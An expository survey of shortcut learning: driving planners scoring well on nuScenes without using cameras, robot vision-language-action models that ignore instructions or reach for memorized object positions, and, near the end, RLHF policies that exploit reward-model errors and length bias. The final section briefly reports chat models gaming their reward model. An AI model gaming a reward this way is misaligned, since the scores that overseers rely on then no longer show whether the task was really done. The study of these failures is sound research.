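In 2023, two research groups matched leading camera-based driving policies on a widely used test with small networks that received no images. One would expect a driving policy to depend heavily on its cameras because cars share the road with other traffic, whereas simulated robots can walk with little feedback partly because nothing gets in their way.

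These policies, known as planners, output the path the car should follow. Their inputs are camera images, a command such as "turn left", and the car's own speed, acceleration and rate of turn, which researchers call the ego status. The test uses nuScenes, a collection of about 1,000 short recorded drives, mainly from Boston and Singapore. At each recorded moment the planner predicts the car's path for the next three seconds, and its error is the average distance between that path and the one the human driver took. A second measure counts how often the predicted path runs into another road user. The planners learn by imitation, so training also rewards them for staying close to the human's path.

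Researchers call this an open-loop test because the planner's output never affects what happens next, whether or not the planner itself uses its observations.

### Matching the cameras without images

In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) built a network called AD-MLP with only 21 inputs. Twelve give the car's position and heading at four recent moments, and the rest give its velocity, acceleration and command. Its average error was 0.29 metres, against 0.37 for VAD, the best camera-based planner in the comparison. With the recent path alone, the error was 0.97 metres. Adding acceleration reduced it to 0.49, then adding velocity reduced it to 0.35, and adding the command reduced it to 0.29. The command reveals part of the answer, because "left" means the human driver moved more than two metres to the left within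 the next three seconds. Leading camera-based planners also receive this command.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the past positions because a human driver had produced them and the rival planners did not receive them. They also added a measure of how often the predicted path crosses a kerb. Their image-free network, Ego-MLP, still matched the best camera-based planners on the two older measures.

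| Planner | Average error (m) | Collisions | Kerb crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-MLP (no images) | 0.35 | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| VAD | 0.37 | 0.33% | 2.47% |
| UniAD | 0.46 | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD without ego status | 1.25 | 1.09% | 3.82% |
| UniAD without ego status | 1.03 | 0.77% | 1.93% |
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 | 1.08% | 8.62% |

Removing ego status from VAD and UniAD more than doubled their errors and left them worse than a rule that drives straight on. The kerb measure ranked the planners differently, because Ego-MLP, which uses no cameras, crossed kerbs almost twice as often as UniAD. Cameras therefore did help planners stay on the road, which the older measures did not show.

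Li and colleagues also built a simple camera-based planner. Its error was 0.55 metres from images alone and fell to 0.35 with the ego status added, which matched Ego-MLP's error. For this design, the cameras therefore added almost nothing on the main measure once the ego status was available. With the ego status, the network's internal map of the scene was mostly active around and behind the car, and the researchers suspect that the network had learned almost nothing from the images.

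### Blank images and false speeds

We cannot tell from Ego-MLP's scores whether VAD uses its cameras, so Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images. It could no longer detect objects or road markings, yet its average error rose only from 0.37 to 0.46 metres. Collisions increased from 0.33 to 0.54 per cent and kerb crossings from 2.47 to 3.71 per cent, so VAD had been making some use of its cameras.

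The researchers then left the images alone and falsified the speed reading. The error was 3.19 metres when the reading was half the true speed, 3.20 when it was one and a half times the true speed, and 6.16 when it was zero. These figures fit a very simple rule. If the length of the planned path is proportional to the reading, then multiplying the true speed v by a factor k produces an error after time t of about

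|k − 1| × v × t

The errors for k = 0.5 and k = 1.5 should then be equal, and the error for k = 0 should be twice as large. The results matched this almost exactly. VAD's planned trajectory got longer or shorter with the speed reading, even though the images still showed the same road.

### Why looking earns so little

Li and colleagues classified 73.9 per cent of the nuScenes data as driving straight ahead. In such scenes a planner can do well by extrapolating from the car's current speed v and acceleration a, since the car covers about vt + ½at² in the next t seconds. The recorded motion also reflects what the human driver saw. Once the driver has begun braking for a red light, the planner can continue the braking without detecting the light.

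Turns, where the road layout matters more, make up only 13 per cent of the test scenes. Without the ego status, the researchers' own planner had an error of 0.81 metres on turns. If better vision halved that error, the overall average would fall by only about five centimetres. Better vision can even appear to make a planner worse. When the researchers also trained the planner to map the road, collisions on turns fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent, but the average error over all scenes rose from 0.55 to 0.96 metres.

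On the recorded drives, a planner can score almost as well as possible on the loss by extending the car's recent motion. Neither the loss nor the recordings are faulty in themselves, but together they create the wrong incentive if the goal is a planner that uses its cameras.

### Copying the previous action

A car's speed results mostly from what its driver did a moment ago, so a planner that projects that speed forward is close to copying the driver's last action. De Haan and colleagues, who described the driver-imitating network that braked only when the brake light was on, call this kind of fault causal confusion. In causal confusion, the imitator relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it.

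Their experiments covered a car that has to climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. They trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, with and without the expert's previous action in the observations. Both versions predicted the expert's moves in held-out demonstrations almost perfectly. When performing the task, the networks that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to do as well as the others or never caught up. Experts often repeat an action, so copying the previous one predicts the demonstrations well. Once the network is in control, the previous action is its own, so copying it repeats the network's mistakes.

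De Haan and colleagues point to the same pattern in an earlier driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner that received the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that did not. But when driving, it covered little more than half the distance that the other planner did and needed an average of 2.94 interventions, compared with 1.30 for the other.

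*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* named this fault the "copycat problem" in 2020. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) groups it with robots that ignore written instructions and with the "inertia problem", in which a planner that knows its speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. It also mentions a dissenting study that attributes the fault to the policy's own errors, which lead it into situations the demonstrations do not cover. The two explanations are compatible, since copying can lead a policy into such situations.

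The remedy de Haan and colleagues propose requires more than recorded data. They train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then either run it with different subsets to see which gets the most reward, or ask an expert what to do in situations where different subsets lead the network to different actions.

### Speed is a legitimate input

An obvious objection is that every driver needs to know how fast the car is going. In a later test, removing speed and acceleration from a camera-based planner lowered its score of about 84 by 1.5 to 2.6 points. A small error with blank images may also mean only that most stretches of road required no change of plan. The researchers did not offer their image-free networks as a way to drive, and Zhai and colleagues call theirs an "impractical toy".

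The objection is right about the input, but a planner must still react when the road changes, and the nuScenes error hardly measures that. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) deleted detected objects one at a time from the internal scene description of the SparseDrive planner. Deleting an object that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much, on average, as deleting one that could not, so this planner does respond to traffic. In some frames, though, deleting an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as deleting a relevant one. Suppressing those irrelevant objects changed the standard measures by less than 0.1 metres.

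### Harder scenes and longer drives

One response was to remove the easy scenes. *NAVSIM* (2024) starts from a larger set of recorded drives and discards scenes where a car that keeps its speed and heading scores above 80 per cent. It also discards those where the human driver scores below 80, usually because of errors in the labels. The planner sees each scene once and commits to a four-second path, which a simulation plays out while other road users follow their recorded paths. The score is

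no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safety margin + 2 × comfort) ÷ 12

The filter cut the constant-speed car's score from 79 to 22 per cent. A network given only the ego status and a navigation goal scored 65.6, camera-based planners about 84 and the human driver 94.8. Cameras now added nearly 20 points. *DriveZero* (2026) has since matched the human's 94.8 using cameras alone.

A planner can score high on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced the live images used by DrivoR, a strong planner, with stored image features from earlier drives past the same spot. These features can show the lanes and the pedestrian crossing, but not the vehicles or people currently on them. The researchers then ran the same comparison on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes where the planner receives new images after every step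 and its driving affects what happens next.

| Input to the planner | NAVSIM score | Bench2Drive routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ego status and live cameras | 93.7 | 30.5% |
| Ego status and memories | 91.1 | 9.5% |
| Ego status only | 72.9 | 2.4% |

On NAVSIM, the memory-based planner drove cautiously where traffic was usually dense, and its initial speed often reflected braking that the human had already begun. Those cues were enough over four seconds. On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill, so the initial speed provides no such cue. But longer tests aren't necessarily demanding. On the HUGSIM simulator, where drives last up to 56 seconds, the memory-based planner still came close, scoring 32.2 against 36.4 with cameras, probably because the routes were mostly straight.

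Better vision does raise scores on the newer benchmarks. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, trained three planners to imitate the internal features of large vision models, which raised scores on the second version of NAVSIM by an average of 7.9 points. Imitating an untrained vision model gave no such gain. The planners improved substantially at staying on the road and keeping to the lane. This fits the memory experiment, since both skills depend mainly on the road layout.

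*Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive as the default test of its kind. AD-MLP, which did very well on nuScenes, completes none of Bench2Drive's routes. In *DriveE2E* (2025), which rebuilds real scenes in a simulator, AD-MLP succeeded about 1 per cent of the time and also had the largest open-loop error. Comparing a planner's path with a human's can therefore still expose a planner that uses no images, if the scenes are varied enough. Interactive tests also allow shortcuts, and *Comfortably Stuck* notes that planners often steer by following the target point that marks the route.

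### Language-based planners

Many recent planners are vision-language-action models, which adapt a language model that can read images so that it outputs movements. He, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?*, removed the images from the input to one such planner, Impromptu-VLA, and left the text describing the car's speed and the last three seconds of driving. Its error on nuScenes rose only from 0.311 to 0.333 metres. In a simulator of dangerous situations, its safety score fell by 14.6 per cent without the images. In one situation, the model slowed for a stationary car when it had the images and drove on when it didn't. But the 14.6 per cent drop is only rough evidence of how much the model used the images, because it collided in 76.6 per cent of runs even with them, and scrambling large blocks of the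 image raised the safety score by 8 per cent.

General-purpose models can also appear competent while making little use of images. De Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision–Language Control*, had such models drive in a simple motorway simulator. A hand-written controller that knew the other cars' positions crashed in 37.5 per cent of runs, while a rule that always slowed down crashed in 3.1 per cent. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, chose "slow" in 308 of 310 decisions and crashed in one run of twelve. Blank-image tests also need a control for inconsistency. Another model gave the same answer to the same image only 21 per cent of the time, so its changed answers to blank images were no more than its usual inconsistency.

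The most direct way to test whether a planner reacts is to put an obstacle in its path. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and parked cars into real scenes at the point the self-driving car would reach within two seconds, changing no other pixels except for the object's shadow. They tested four vision-language-action models and two planners built on video generators. When the four planners trained on NAVSIM could see a pedestrian two seconds ahead, their plans scored only 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points higher on safety than plans made without the pedestrian in view. ReCogDrive, which gained the least, scores 90.8 on the ordinary NAVSIM test. Excluding cases where even hard braking would have been too late barely changed the results.

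Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 did better, with a gain of 35.7 points on scenes like those it had trained on, but 62 per cent of its plans were still unsafe. The pedestrian often appeared in the Alpamayo models' written reasoning, yet the models failed to brake. A short round of training on edited scenes made ReCogDrive brake hard, even for unfamiliar objects and in unedited scenes, with little harm to its ordinary driving. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the part of the network that outputs the path, so the rest must already have supplied enough information about the hazard.

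## Robot arms that ignore the instruction or the object's position

The planners that failed to brake for an inserted pedestrian were vision-language-action models, which can also control robot arms. A person types an instruction such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and the model has to find the bottle in its camera images and move the arm to it. Researchers have found two much simpler policies that can look just as competent. One ignores the instruction and does the task that usually goes with the scene, and the other reaches for the place where the named object stood during training.

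Many of these models have two parts. A vision-language model, already trained on images and text, turns the camera images and the instruction into internal features, and an action module turns those features into a short series of movements. Designers then fine-tune the model to imitate recorded demonstrations. The most common test is LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four suites: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Leading models succeed in well over 90 per cent of its trials. RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen with tasks such as putting a can in a drawer and closing it.

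### Scenes that give the instruction away

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on kitchen demonstrations with the instructions hidden. It succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials across 24 RoboCasa tasks, compared with 47.8 per cent for the same design trained with instructions. With 50 trials per task, part of that small gap could be due to chance.

They repeated the experiment on LIBERO. In a related experiment, *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had been trained with instructions, removing the instructions only at test time. The table shows the success rates without instructions, in per cent. With instructions, every model scored between 85 and 99 per cent on every suite.

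| Suite | Trained without instructions | OpenVLA-OFT, removed at test | π0.5, removed at test | π0, removed at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 90.2 | 83.2 | 68.2 | 28.0 |
| Object | 99.6 | 98.2 | 56.6 | 26.8 |
| Long | 86.0 | 85.0 | 71.6 | 15.6 |
| Goal | 9.8 | 10.0 | 10.2 | 3.4 |

The Goal suite is the exception because its ten tasks share one scene. An arm that always did the same task there would score 10 per cent, and three of the four models scored almost exactly that. In the other suites, each scene goes with a single task, so the picture alone is enough to determine the task.

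The first column measures the instruction's value of information, and by that measure three of the suites hardly require language, whether or not an ordinary model uses it. The other columns test whether trained models depend on the instruction, and the results differ. π0's average fell from 94.2 to 18.5 per cent without language, although Fang and colleagues describe all three models as keeping high performance. Some of that fall may have occurred because an empty instruction is an unfamiliar input.

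### How little it costs to ignore the instruction

A short calculation explains why training on such data gives a model little reason to use language. Let V be the image, L the instruction and A the action. The information that the action and the instruction share, once the image is known, is

I(A;L|V) = H(L|V) − H(L|A,V) ≤ H(L|V)

The inequality holds because the subtracted entropy cannot be negative. The left-hand side is also a difference in training loss. If the training loss is the negative log probability that the network gives to the demonstrator's action, the lowest achievable average loss is H(A|V) from the image alone and H(A|V,L) from the image and instruction together. The difference is I(A;L|V), so ignoring the instruction raises the lowest achievable loss by at most H(L|V), the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene.

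Suppose a kitchen scene goes with "put the can in the drawer" in 95 per cent of demonstrations and with one other instruction in the rest. Then

H(L|V) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

The limit is zero with one instruction per scene. It would be one bit with two equally common instructions and 3.3 bits with ten, as in the Goal suite.

Ignoring the instruction also mostly raises training error in the first few frames of a demonstration. Once the arm has set off towards the drawer, the image shows which task is under way. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe the same imbalance between images and instructions in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, noting that a demonstration with T frames supplies T image-action pairs but only one instruction.

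Varied data raise the limit. Lian and colleagues also trained models with and without instructions on two large collections of real-robot demonstrations. The training loss was 0.08 with instructions and 0.13 without. That is about 60 per cent higher without instructions, so the instructions evidently helped, although Lian and colleagues call the two losses comparable. The losses are not in bits, because the model does not output probabilities. In a simulator whose scenes looked unfamiliar, the model trained without instructions almost never succeeded, while the model trained with them succeeded in 55.2 per cent of trials.

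The bound describes the data, not the network. As with the parcels whose barcodes always matched their colours, it can be zero whether the model relies on the scene or on the instruction, and only a test that separates the two can show which it uses. Lian and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that, if the bound is zero, a model cannot learn any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image supplies.

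### Moving things and changing the request

Ordinary LIBERO scores cannot distinguish a policy that ignores the instruction or the object's position from one that uses them, because the test tasks repeat the training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and success condition stay the same, and the starting positions change by amounts too small to notice. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changes the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. Models that had scored above 90 per cent fell to zero under some of these changes.

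When they replaced the salad dressing with a tin of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. It also made almost the same movement when the instruction was "xxx". When Zhou and colleagues moved the target gradually, success for OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero beyond 0.2 units on the simulator's scale, while the newer π0.5 continued to succeed up to about 0.4. With the objects rearranged in the Goal suite, π0.5 succeeded in 38 per cent of trials and the other two models in none.

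*LIBERO-Plus* is broader. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, put ten models through seven kinds of change. These are the success rates, in per cent, for three of the models:

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera position | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
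| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

Many of these drops in performance show that a model is fragile, but not that it learned a shortcut. Moving the camera, for example, makes the task harder even for a model that looks for the right object. The layout test gives better evidence of a shortcut. Adding distracting objects hardly affected several models, but moving the target did, which suggests that they had learned a fixed position for the target.

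The small effect of rewording is ambiguous for another reason, since a model can succeed on a reworded instruction by understanding it or by ignoring it. Fei and colleagues therefore gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its score on the Object suite barely changed. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. The models did rely on the camera images, since success fell to nearly zero when every image was blacked out.

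Scores on *LIBERO-Plus* have risen since then. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8 per cent across all seven changes, 2.1 points above π0.5, and 91.2 per cent when the wording changes. A high score for rewording is still weak evidence that a model follows language, because the reworded instruction describes the same task.

Fang and colleagues wrote new instructions that a capable arm could carry out in the old scenes. OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7 per cent of trials but completed the scene's original task in 78.6 per cent. π0.5 touched the requested object in 30.8 per cent and completed the original task in 60.9 per cent. When the researchers kept the new instructions but removed the object used in the original task, the average across three models rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent for touching the right object and from 20 to 40 per cent for completing the new task. The models could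 therefore do some of these tasks, but the familiar object had been diverting the arm.

### Two different shortcuts

An arm that returns to an object's old place could be following the scene or the instruction, because both indicate that place. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, used a pair of counterfactual tests to distinguish these two explanations in six models on five tasks from the Object suite. They recorded where the gripper first closed and counted it as a reach if it closed on the requested object.

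The first test swapped the requested object with another one and kept the instruction the same. In 796 of 800 trials, five models closed the gripper where the object had been during training, and they never closed it on the object itself. π0.5 found the object in 42 of 200 trials.

In the second test, they left the scene unchanged but asked for a different object in it, which had stood elsewhere in the training scenes for that object. Where the arm goes shows which of three rules it follows. An arm that relies on the scene goes to the original task's location. An arm that has memorized a location for each name goes to where the requested object stood in training, though something else is there now. Only an arm that looks for the requested object goes to it. The table shows where the gripper first closed, as a percentage of 100 or 200 trials.

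| Model | Object swapped: on the object | Object swapped: training place | New request: scene's original place | New request: named object's training place | New request: on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 0 | 100 | 83.5 | 15 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 0 | 99.5 | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 | 98.5 | 0 |
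| π0.5 | 21 | 60.5 | 18 | 78.5 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues call the first pattern the scene shortcut and the second the instruction shortcut. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA follow the scene. The three π models use the object's name as a proxy cue for a place. Because they respond to language, they would have passed a test that only checked whether the arm changed course with the instruction. All six models had learned from LIBERO demonstrations in which the scene, the name and the place always agreed, so the data did not determine which cue to use, and the models came to rely on different ones.

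### Attention on the object, gripper at the old place

The π models might fail because they can no longer identify the soup in the image. To check, Zhang and colleagues examined attention, the weights that determine how much each element of the input draws on each of the others. They measured how strongly the words of an object's name attended to the image patch where the object now stood.

In π0.5, attention followed the object named in the instruction. Across nine objects that the researchers had moved, attention from the object's name to the image patch showing the object averaged 6.4 times the average for the whole image. When the instruction named something else, attention to that patch was only 1.3 times the image average. For π0, π0-FAST, OpenVLA-OFT and SmolVLA, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5 even when the instruction named the object. The vision-language model that the three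 π models were built on shows the same shift of attention as π0.5, but π0 and π0-FAST had already lost it during general robot training, before fine-tuning on LIBERO.

π0.5 appears to locate the soup but usually sends the arm to where the soup used to be. Attention weights, like saliency maps, cannot establish which information controls the arm, so the researchers cut connections inside the network to find out.

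### Cutting the two routes from instruction to action

The instruction can reach π0.5's action module through two pathways. In the grounding pathway, image patch features attend to the instruction, and the action module attends to those features. In the direct pathway, the action module attends to the instruction itself. Setting the relevant attention weights to zero in every layer blocks one pathway without affecting the other or changing the image or instruction. Blank instructions and black images are hard to interpret as tests because they are unfamiliar inputs. Blocking a pathway avoids that problem, although the model wasn't trained with those weights set to zero.

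Cutting each pathway tests a different hypothesis. If π0.5 locates the object but never uses that location, cutting the grounding pathway should change nothing. If the direct pathway sends the arm to the object's old position, cutting it should make the arm reach the object more often.

Zhang and colleagues ran 200 trials with moved objects for each condition. In two of the five tasks, the object had moved to a spot the arm might go to anyway, so they did not count reaches in those tasks but kept the trials in the total of 200. The intact network reached the object 29 times, compared with 0 times with the grounding pathway closed and 64 times with the direct pathway closed. Closing the direct pathway also raised task completions, counted across all five tasks, from 15 to 81. With both pathways closed, the network reached the object 4 times, so the gain depended on the grounding pathway. A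 repeat with 250 trials gave 35 reaches for the intact network, 0 without the grounding pathway and 71 without the direct pathway.

They also tested what the direct pathway carries by giving it a different instruction from the one the image features received. In a task about orange juice, when the action module received another object's instruction, the gripper went to that object's training position in 16 of 50 trials. It never went there when the module received the juice instruction or no instruction.

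In familiar scenes, closing the direct pathway made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. In the repeat, the arm also reached the object in 213 of 250 trials with the grounding pathway closed. Either pathway is usually enough when the object is in its usual place, because locating it and remembering its position lead to the same spot. A tester who closed these pathways only in the training scenes might conclude that the direct pathway is redundant, when it is the main cause of π0.5's failures once the object moves.

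A policy can perform well while following a simple rule, and a network can contain information that it does not use to choose its actions. The CoinRun network, for example, had a coin feature that did not control the network's actions. π0.5 is a subtler case because the object's location does influence the arm, but the arm usually goes to a memorized location instead.

This account explains only part of the problem. With the direct pathway closed, π0.5 still missed the moved object in 96 of 200 trials, even on a looser count that includes reaches in all five tasks. Neither cut produced any strict reaches in π0 in the main experiment, as expected of a model whose attention does not follow the object. The cause can also vary within one model. π0.5's attention does not pick out the barbecue sauce by name, and strengthening the grounding pathway did not help it reach the sauce in the swapped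 scenes.

### Correcting the model while it runs

The cuts suggest a repair that needs no retraining. π0.5 produces movements by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps, and at each step the network outputs a direction of adjustment, v. Zhang and colleagues compute v three times, once normally and once with each pathway closed, and combine the results:

new v = v + 5 × (v − v without grounding) − (v − v without the direct pathway)

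The first bracket is the effect of grounding, which the method amplifies, and the second is the effect of the direct pathway, which the method removes. For the grounding term, the method blocks only the part of the pathway that carries object names to the main camera's image.

On the LIBERO-PRO Object suite with moved objects, the method raised the share of trials in which the arm reached the object from 22.0 to 52.6 per cent, and the success rate from 16.6 to 40.8 per cent. Success on the original tasks fell from 96.7 to 95.2 per cent. The researchers had chosen the weights partly on the same tasks, but the gain held on trials with tasks and starting states that were not used to choose the weights, where the reach rate rose from 18.2 to 42.5 per cent. Each decision takes about 50 per cent longer. The method barely helped π0, which reached the object in 6 of 500 trials instead of 0, because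 it had no useful grounding to amplify.

Fang and colleagues had earlier proposed a simpler correction called counterfactual action guidance. It computes the action with and without the instruction and exaggerates the difference:

new action = action without instruction + w × (action with instruction − action without)

On their own benchmark of new requests, this raised the share of trials in which π0.5 touched the right object from 30.8 to 40.5 per cent, or to 46.3 per cent with a separately trained vision-only model as the reference. It works against the scene shortcut but can make the instruction shortcut worse, because it amplifies every effect of the instruction, including the pull towards a remembered place. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on the moved alphabet soup, the arm reached the soup in only 5 of 50 trials, down from 21, and in most trials the gripper closed on the butter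 that now stood in the soup's old place.

### Changing the training

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tried to make visual cues harder to use during training. Their demonstrations covered two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle, and their tests paired each instruction with the other task's angle. They added a small classifier that predicts the task from the image features. Training improves the classifier while adjusting the visual part of the network to make the task harder to predict.

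When the camera angles were swapped between tasks, the method raised π0's success from 0 to 48 per cent. The share of trials in which π0 attempted the task that matched the camera angle fell from 99 per cent to 0, and success on the familiar pairings stayed at about 70 per cent. On a real robot, where a cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the task, the small model SmolVLA-V1 went from following those cues every time to following the instruction every time, though that result comes from one training run. The method was less reliable with π0.5. It worked in two of three runs, and average success on the familiar pairings fell from 66 to 45 per cent.

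A classifier trained afterwards could still predict the task from the image features. Gerigk and colleagues conclude that their method leaves the cue in place but keeps changing how the network represents it, which makes the instruction a more consistent signal. They also tried penalizing attention from the action module to the image. This raised their measure of language's influence above 90 per cent in every model, but π0 still followed the camera angle in 68 per cent of trials.

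The experiments suggest that the data alone do not cause shortcuts. SmolVLA, trained on the same demonstrations, never attempted the task that matched the camera angle, even without the repair, although it seldom completed the right task either. Replacing only its vision-language model brought the shortcut back. But the tests did not move the targets to new places, so an arm that had memorized a place for each instruction would have passed them.

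In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute this failure to how the action module is initialised. It usually starts with random weights and learns from demonstrations in which images vary far more than instructions, so it picks up visual shortcuts early. They first train the module on images and actions alone, with the vision-language model frozen, until it can produce sensible movements. They then add new layers that read the instruction and train everything together. In their comparison on LIBERO-PRO, this method scored 27 per cent, averaged across tests with moved objects and changed requests, compared with 14 per cent for *LangForce* and 11 per cent for π0.5.

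Lian and colleagues built *LangForce* to fix the problem they found in their experiments without instructions. It rewards the model for actions that make the instruction easier to guess than it is from the image alone. It raised RoboCasa success from 47.8 to 52.6 per cent. On LIBERO-PRO's Spatial suite, it succeeded in 48 per cent of trials with a changed request, against 1 per cent for π0.5, but in only 11 per cent of trials with moved objects, against 20 per cent for π0.5. Xu and colleagues suspect that tying actions so tightly to language suppresses the visual cues needed to find an object in a new place.

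Zhang and colleagues used one protocol to test several repairs, including RSS, which also requires training. The figures are percentages. The first column averages all four suites of ordinary LIBERO, and the other columns average the Spatial, Object and Goal suites of LIBERO-PRO.

| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO: success | Moved object: reach | Moved object: success | Changed request: reach | Changed request: success |
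|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7 | 62.6 | 31.7 | 44.6 | 29.6 |
| π0.5 with instruction guidance | 87.7 | 61.1 | 29.6 | 47.7 | 32.1 |
| π0.5 with pathway guidance | 95.2 | 76.5 | 44.7 | 50.4 | 34.3 |
| APT | 96.1 | 54.9 | 18.8 | 50.1 | 30.9 |
| RSS | 96.6 | 78.7 | 46.1 | 58.8 | 37.1 |

APT does worse than π0.5 with moved objects in this table, but better in the paper that introduced it. π0.5 also succeeds with about 30 per cent of changed requests in this table, compared with 0 or 1 per cent in the APT paper. Neither paper explains the difference, so LIBERO-PRO scores are safer to compare within a paper than between papers. Success rates also understate how often the arm finds the right object. No method ever succeeded at six of the twenty Goal and Spatial tasks with moved objects, although π0.5 usually reached the target in five of those six.

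### Demonstrating more than one task per scene

The most direct fix is to change the data so that the policy can no longer infer the instruction from the scene. Fang and colleagues tried this on a real arm. Each scene allowed three tasks, and they recorded 20 demonstrations of one task and zero, one or two of each of the others. They then fine-tuned π0.5 on this data and tested it on four of the rarer tasks, with ten trials each.

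| Demonstrations of each rarer task | H(L\|V) in bits | π0.5: successes of 40 | With instruction guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 22 | 30 |

The second column applies the bound to these counts, treating all demonstrations as equally long. With two demonstrations of each rarer task, the maximum penalty for ignoring the instruction rises from 0 to 0.82 bits, and successes rise from 3 to 22. Some of that gain must come from practice at the movements, since the arm had not been trained on those tasks in the scene before. But guidance improves results at every level without teaching the arm new movements, which suggests that practice is not the whole explanation.

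Lian and colleagues also recommend collecting more scenes in which several tasks are possible, which they call the fundamental solution. They developed their own method because so many existing demonstrations pair each scene with one task, and recording or relabelling demonstrations on that scale would be expensive.

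## Chat models rewarded for long answers and for answers scored without the question

A network can infer a question from its answer, much as a robot's policy can infer its instruction from the scene. This matters for chat models because a second network, called a reward model, usually grades their answers during training. The policy is the language model, its observation is the conversation so far, and its action is the answer. Designers want the reward model to judge how well the answer serves the question, but researchers have found some reward models that depend heavily on the answer's length and others that rank answers much the same way when the question is removed.

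### From comparisons to a reward

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps:

1. Designers train a language model until it can follow a user's questions.
2. They collect comparisons, each with a question, two answers and a record of which answer someone preferred, and fit a reward model to them.
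3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO makes highly scored answers more likely.

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several training stages. Designers also use reinforcement learning on tasks such as maths and code, where software can check the result.

For a question x and an answer y, the reward model outputs one number, R(x,y). Designers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

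P(y₁ over y₂ | x) = e^R(x,y₁) / (e^R(x,y₁) + e^R(x,y₂)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(x,y₁) − R(x,y₂)))

Brown and Young used the same formula for their maze agents' choices between objects. Equal scores give each option a probability of 50 per cent, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring option 73 per cent and a gap of 2 gives it 88 per cent. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to every score for one question doesn't change them, and the scores have no fixed zero.

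In the third step, the language model π learns to maximize the average of

R(x,y) − λ × D_KL(π(y|x) ‖ π₀(y|x))

Here π₀ is the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL, measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π₀, and λ sets how heavily that change is penalized. The objective includes this penalty because the reward model only approximates what people want. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes what usually happens when training isn't restrained enough. The answers improve at first, then the policy begins to exploit the reward model's errors and becomes repetitive or overcautious.

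### How much of the gain was length

Chat models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from the added length alone. They trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of comparisons between answers. In WebGPT, people judged long answers to general questions. In Stack, upvotes ranked answers to technical questions. In RLCD, software generated the better and worse replies in a conversation, for example by asking a model to be unhelpful to get the worse one.

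The researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of one) and compared average rewards before and after training within each band. If the policy had only moved to longer answers, the reward within each band would stay the same. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that knows nothing except the answer's length:

R(y) = 1 − |length of y ÷ L − 1|

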